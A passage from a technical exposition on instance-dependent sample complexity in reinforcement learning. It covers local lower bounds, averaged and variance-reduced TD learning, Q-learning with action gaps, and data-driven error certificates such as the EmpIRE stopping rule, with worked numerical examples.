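| λ | Loss of value on leaving, γ = 0.9 | Samples per state, γ = 0.9 | Samples per state, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 9,100 | 10.4 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 910 | 104,000 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 91 | 1,040 |

Making the effective horizon ten times longer multiplies the data needed by about 1,100 in the first row but only 11 in the last. The sample sizes in the last row are below the theorem's minimum, so those two figures are extrapolations. Pananjady and Wainwright suspect that the minimum could be lower when rewards have no noise.

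Simulations tested the prediction on this family with 10,000 samples per state and 1,000 trials for each setting. On a plot of log error against log 1/(1−γ), the fitted slopes agreed well with the predicted values of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. In another example, a three-state system, the error grows only like 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the worst-case bound overstates the data this system needs by a factor of 100.

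The term with span(V) matters when a rare transition leads to an extreme value. Suppose many states each have a one-in-a-million chance of such a transition, and the analyst draws 10,000 samples from each. The transition will appear once in the samples from a few states, and the plug-in method will estimate its probability there as 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. Pananjady and Wainwright reduce this error by splitting the samples into groups, averaging the value within each group and taking the median of the averages. In their simulations of such systems, this consistently beat the plug-in method. But an event that appears in only a few groups has little effect on the median, so this method estimates the chance of a rare collision poorly.

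### Which methods reach the local limit

A lower bound on the error for a single system would be trivial, because a method that always reports 7 has no error when the true value is 7. Khamaru and colleagues therefore pair the system with a slightly different one and require a method to do well on both. In the hardest alternative, next states with above-average values are a little more likely, but the change is too small for N samples to detect reliably. With known rewards, every method has an expected error of at least a constant times γν/√N on one of the two systems.

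The quantity ν resembles C but combines the contributions of different states as the square root of the sum of their squares. Samples from different states are independent, so their errors partly cancel. If ten states contribute 1 each, C is 10 and ν is about 3.2, and the sample size suggested by ν is ten times smaller. In the two-state family, ν and C are equal.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a common way to estimate values without storing a transition table. After each sample, it moves the estimate for a state a fraction of the way towards r + γV(s′), where V is the current estimate. Averaging the successive estimates reduces the noise. With suitable step sizes, averaged TD learning reaches the lowest possible error for each system as N goes to infinity.

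In simulations with limited data, averaged TD learning benefited too little from the easier systems. Khamaru and colleagues ran it on the two-state family with λ = 0.5 and 1.5, using 8/(1−γ)² and 8/(1−γ)³ samples per state, or 800 and 8,000 at γ = 0.9. For these two values of λ, respectively, an optimal method would have slopes of 0 and −1 with the smaller samples and −0.5 and −1.5 with the larger ones. The fitted slopes for averaged TD learning were higher, probably because the noise in each update depends on the current estimate, which is still inaccurate early on. The proof for infinite data relies on that extra noise vanishing.

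Variance reduction removes much of this noise. The method fixes a reference estimate and uses a large batch of samples to compute its average update accurately. Each later step needs only the difference between the current and reference estimates at a sampled next state. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be good or bad. The current estimate assigns these two states values of 9.9 and 0.1, and the reference assigns them 9.8 and 0.2. The current estimate at the sampled state has a standard deviation of 4.9, while the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The method repeats the process with a better reference each time.

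Khamaru and colleagues prove that this reaches the local limit, up to logarithms, once N is about 1/(1−γ)³, or 1,000 samples per state in the running example. Their lower bound can apply once N is about 1/(1−γ)², and they don't know whether either minimum sample size is necessary. In simulations with λ = 0.5, 1 and 2, the errors fell with roughly the predicted slopes of −0.5, −1 and −2. These simulations cover only two-state systems, so the theorem is the main evidence for larger ones.

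### Best values and nearly tied actions

Estimating the best achievable value is harder because the best policy is unknown too. Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2021) show in *Instance-optimality in optimal value estimation* that the local difficulty is the largest ν among all optimal policies. For example, if a safe route is always worth 7 and a risky one is worth 7 on average, both are optimal. The analyst still needs accurate data on the risky route, because the best value would be higher if that route were slightly better than it looked.

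A variance-reduced form of Q-learning reaches this limit up to logarithms, provided that no wrong policy looks too much like an optimal one. To measure this, let a policy choose one action and then act optimally. The policy's loss is the largest expected discounted loss this causes, over all starting states and first actions. The gap Δ is the smallest such loss among policies that aren't optimal. If the optimal policy is unique, the theorem needs slightly more than

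max{1, 1/Δ²} / (1−γ)³

samples per state-action pair, up to constants and logarithms. In the running example this is 1,000 for Δ = 1, 100,000 for Δ = 0.1 and 10 million for Δ = 0.01. (A second version of the theorem replaces uniqueness with a condition on how smoothly the best policy changes with the estimated values.)

The last figure is a hundred times the worst-case planning rate at ε = 0.1, so near-ties can't make planning that hard. If the worse action loses 0.01 per step, choosing it every time lowers the value by at most 0.01/(1−γ) = 0.1. The proof needs the condition on Δ to show that the error matches the local limit. The lower bound does not require it, and Khamaru and colleagues leave this difference for future work.

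The experiment used the method with λ = 0.5 on a two-action version of the two-state family, where the gap Δ is at least 0.75. The number of samples grew like 1/(1−γ)³, which in the worst case would keep the error constant as the horizon grew, so the slope of log error against log horizon would be 0. The local theory predicts a slope of −0.50, and the fit over 1,000 trials per setting gave −0.45. Making the horizon ten times longer therefore reduced the error by a factor of about 2.8, close to the predicted 3.2. Because Δ is so large here, the experiment provides little evidence about near-ties.

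### From local complexity to a certificate

A certificate needs an upper error bound that the analyst can calculate from the data. The bound can't depend on C or ν, because computing them requires the true transition probabilities and values. Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning*, make this criticism of most earlier work, including their own. Those earlier results explain why a method did well on a system, but an analyst can't use them to decide when to stop sampling.

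| Result | Error bound from data? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pananjady and Wainwright, bound with C | no | the true system |
| Pananjady and Wainwright, bound with estimates | yes | numerical constants |
| Khamaru and colleagues (2020), one policy | no | the true system |
| Khamaru and colleagues (2021), best values | no | the true system |
| Khamaru and colleagues (2022) | yes | constants of the underlying method |

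Pananjady and Wainwright obtain their second bound by replacing P, V and σ with estimates. To guard against a misleadingly small observed variance, they show that the true σ is at most twice the observed one, plus twice the error in the estimated values, plus a constant times span(V)√(L/N). The error in the estimated values then appears on both sides of the inequality. With enough data, its coefficient on the right is small, so they can solve for the error. But the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so the bound still can't be calculated as a number.

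The 2022 method starts from any procedure that reaches the local limit and uses held-out samples to estimate how one-step errors build up. The resulting error bound has explicit constants except for two factors, φ_f and φ_s, which come from the underlying procedure. A stopping rule called EmpIRE computes the bound, stops if it is below ε, and otherwise roughly doubles the data. It also halves the allowed error probability at each check, which adds little to the data needed because the checks are far apart. Khamaru and colleagues prove that EmpIRE needs no more data, up to constants and logarithms, than a method that has access to its true error.

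In simulations on the two-state family with λ = 1 and 1.5, EmpIRE used up to about 1,000 times fewer samples than the worst-case guarantee requires. The savings were largest for γ near 0.99. The true error was usually far below the calculated bound, so EmpIRE could have stopped even earlier. However, worst-case bounds are known to be very loose for these systems, so the savings elsewhere could be much smaller.

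In the running example, for 95% confidence at all 1,000 states, the theorem requires about 256,000 held-out samples per state and at least 384,000 × φ_f² others, however easy the system is. Since φ_f is never below 1, the minimum is 640,000 samples per state. For variance-reduced evaluation, φ_f² is of order log(S/δ). If it equals that logarithm, 11 here, the minimum rises to 4.5 million, slightly more than the 4.3 million from Hoeffding's inequality. With γ = 0.99, the same assumptions give a minimum of 450 million, compared with 52 billion from Hoeffding's inequality, so the method is much more promising for long horizons.

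Khamaru and colleagues extend the approach to the best achievable values. Such certificates still get less attention than minimax rates. Chen and colleagues organise their 2026 monograph around those rates and discuss confidence intervals only briefly, among its extensions. However, programs based on confidence sequences, such as those of Kueffner and colleagues, give numerical bounds that adapt to the data.

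For one controller and one start state, an analyst can get an adaptive certificate with elementary tools. The variance of the discounted total is at most its average squared distance from any fixed number, such as 7. The squared distance from 7 lies between 0 and 49, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound its average. Suppose that average is 1 in a pilot of 5,000 runs. Then the variance is at most 1.95 with 97.5% confidence, and the analyst needs about 2,430 fresh runs to apply Bernstein's inequality with the remaining 2.5% error probability. Including the pilot, this takes about 7,430 runs, or 490,000 transition samples instead of 1.5 million. If the pilot shows a large variance, the analyst can return to Hoeffding's formula, but will need 27,050 fresh runs on top of the pilot because only 2.5% error probability is left.
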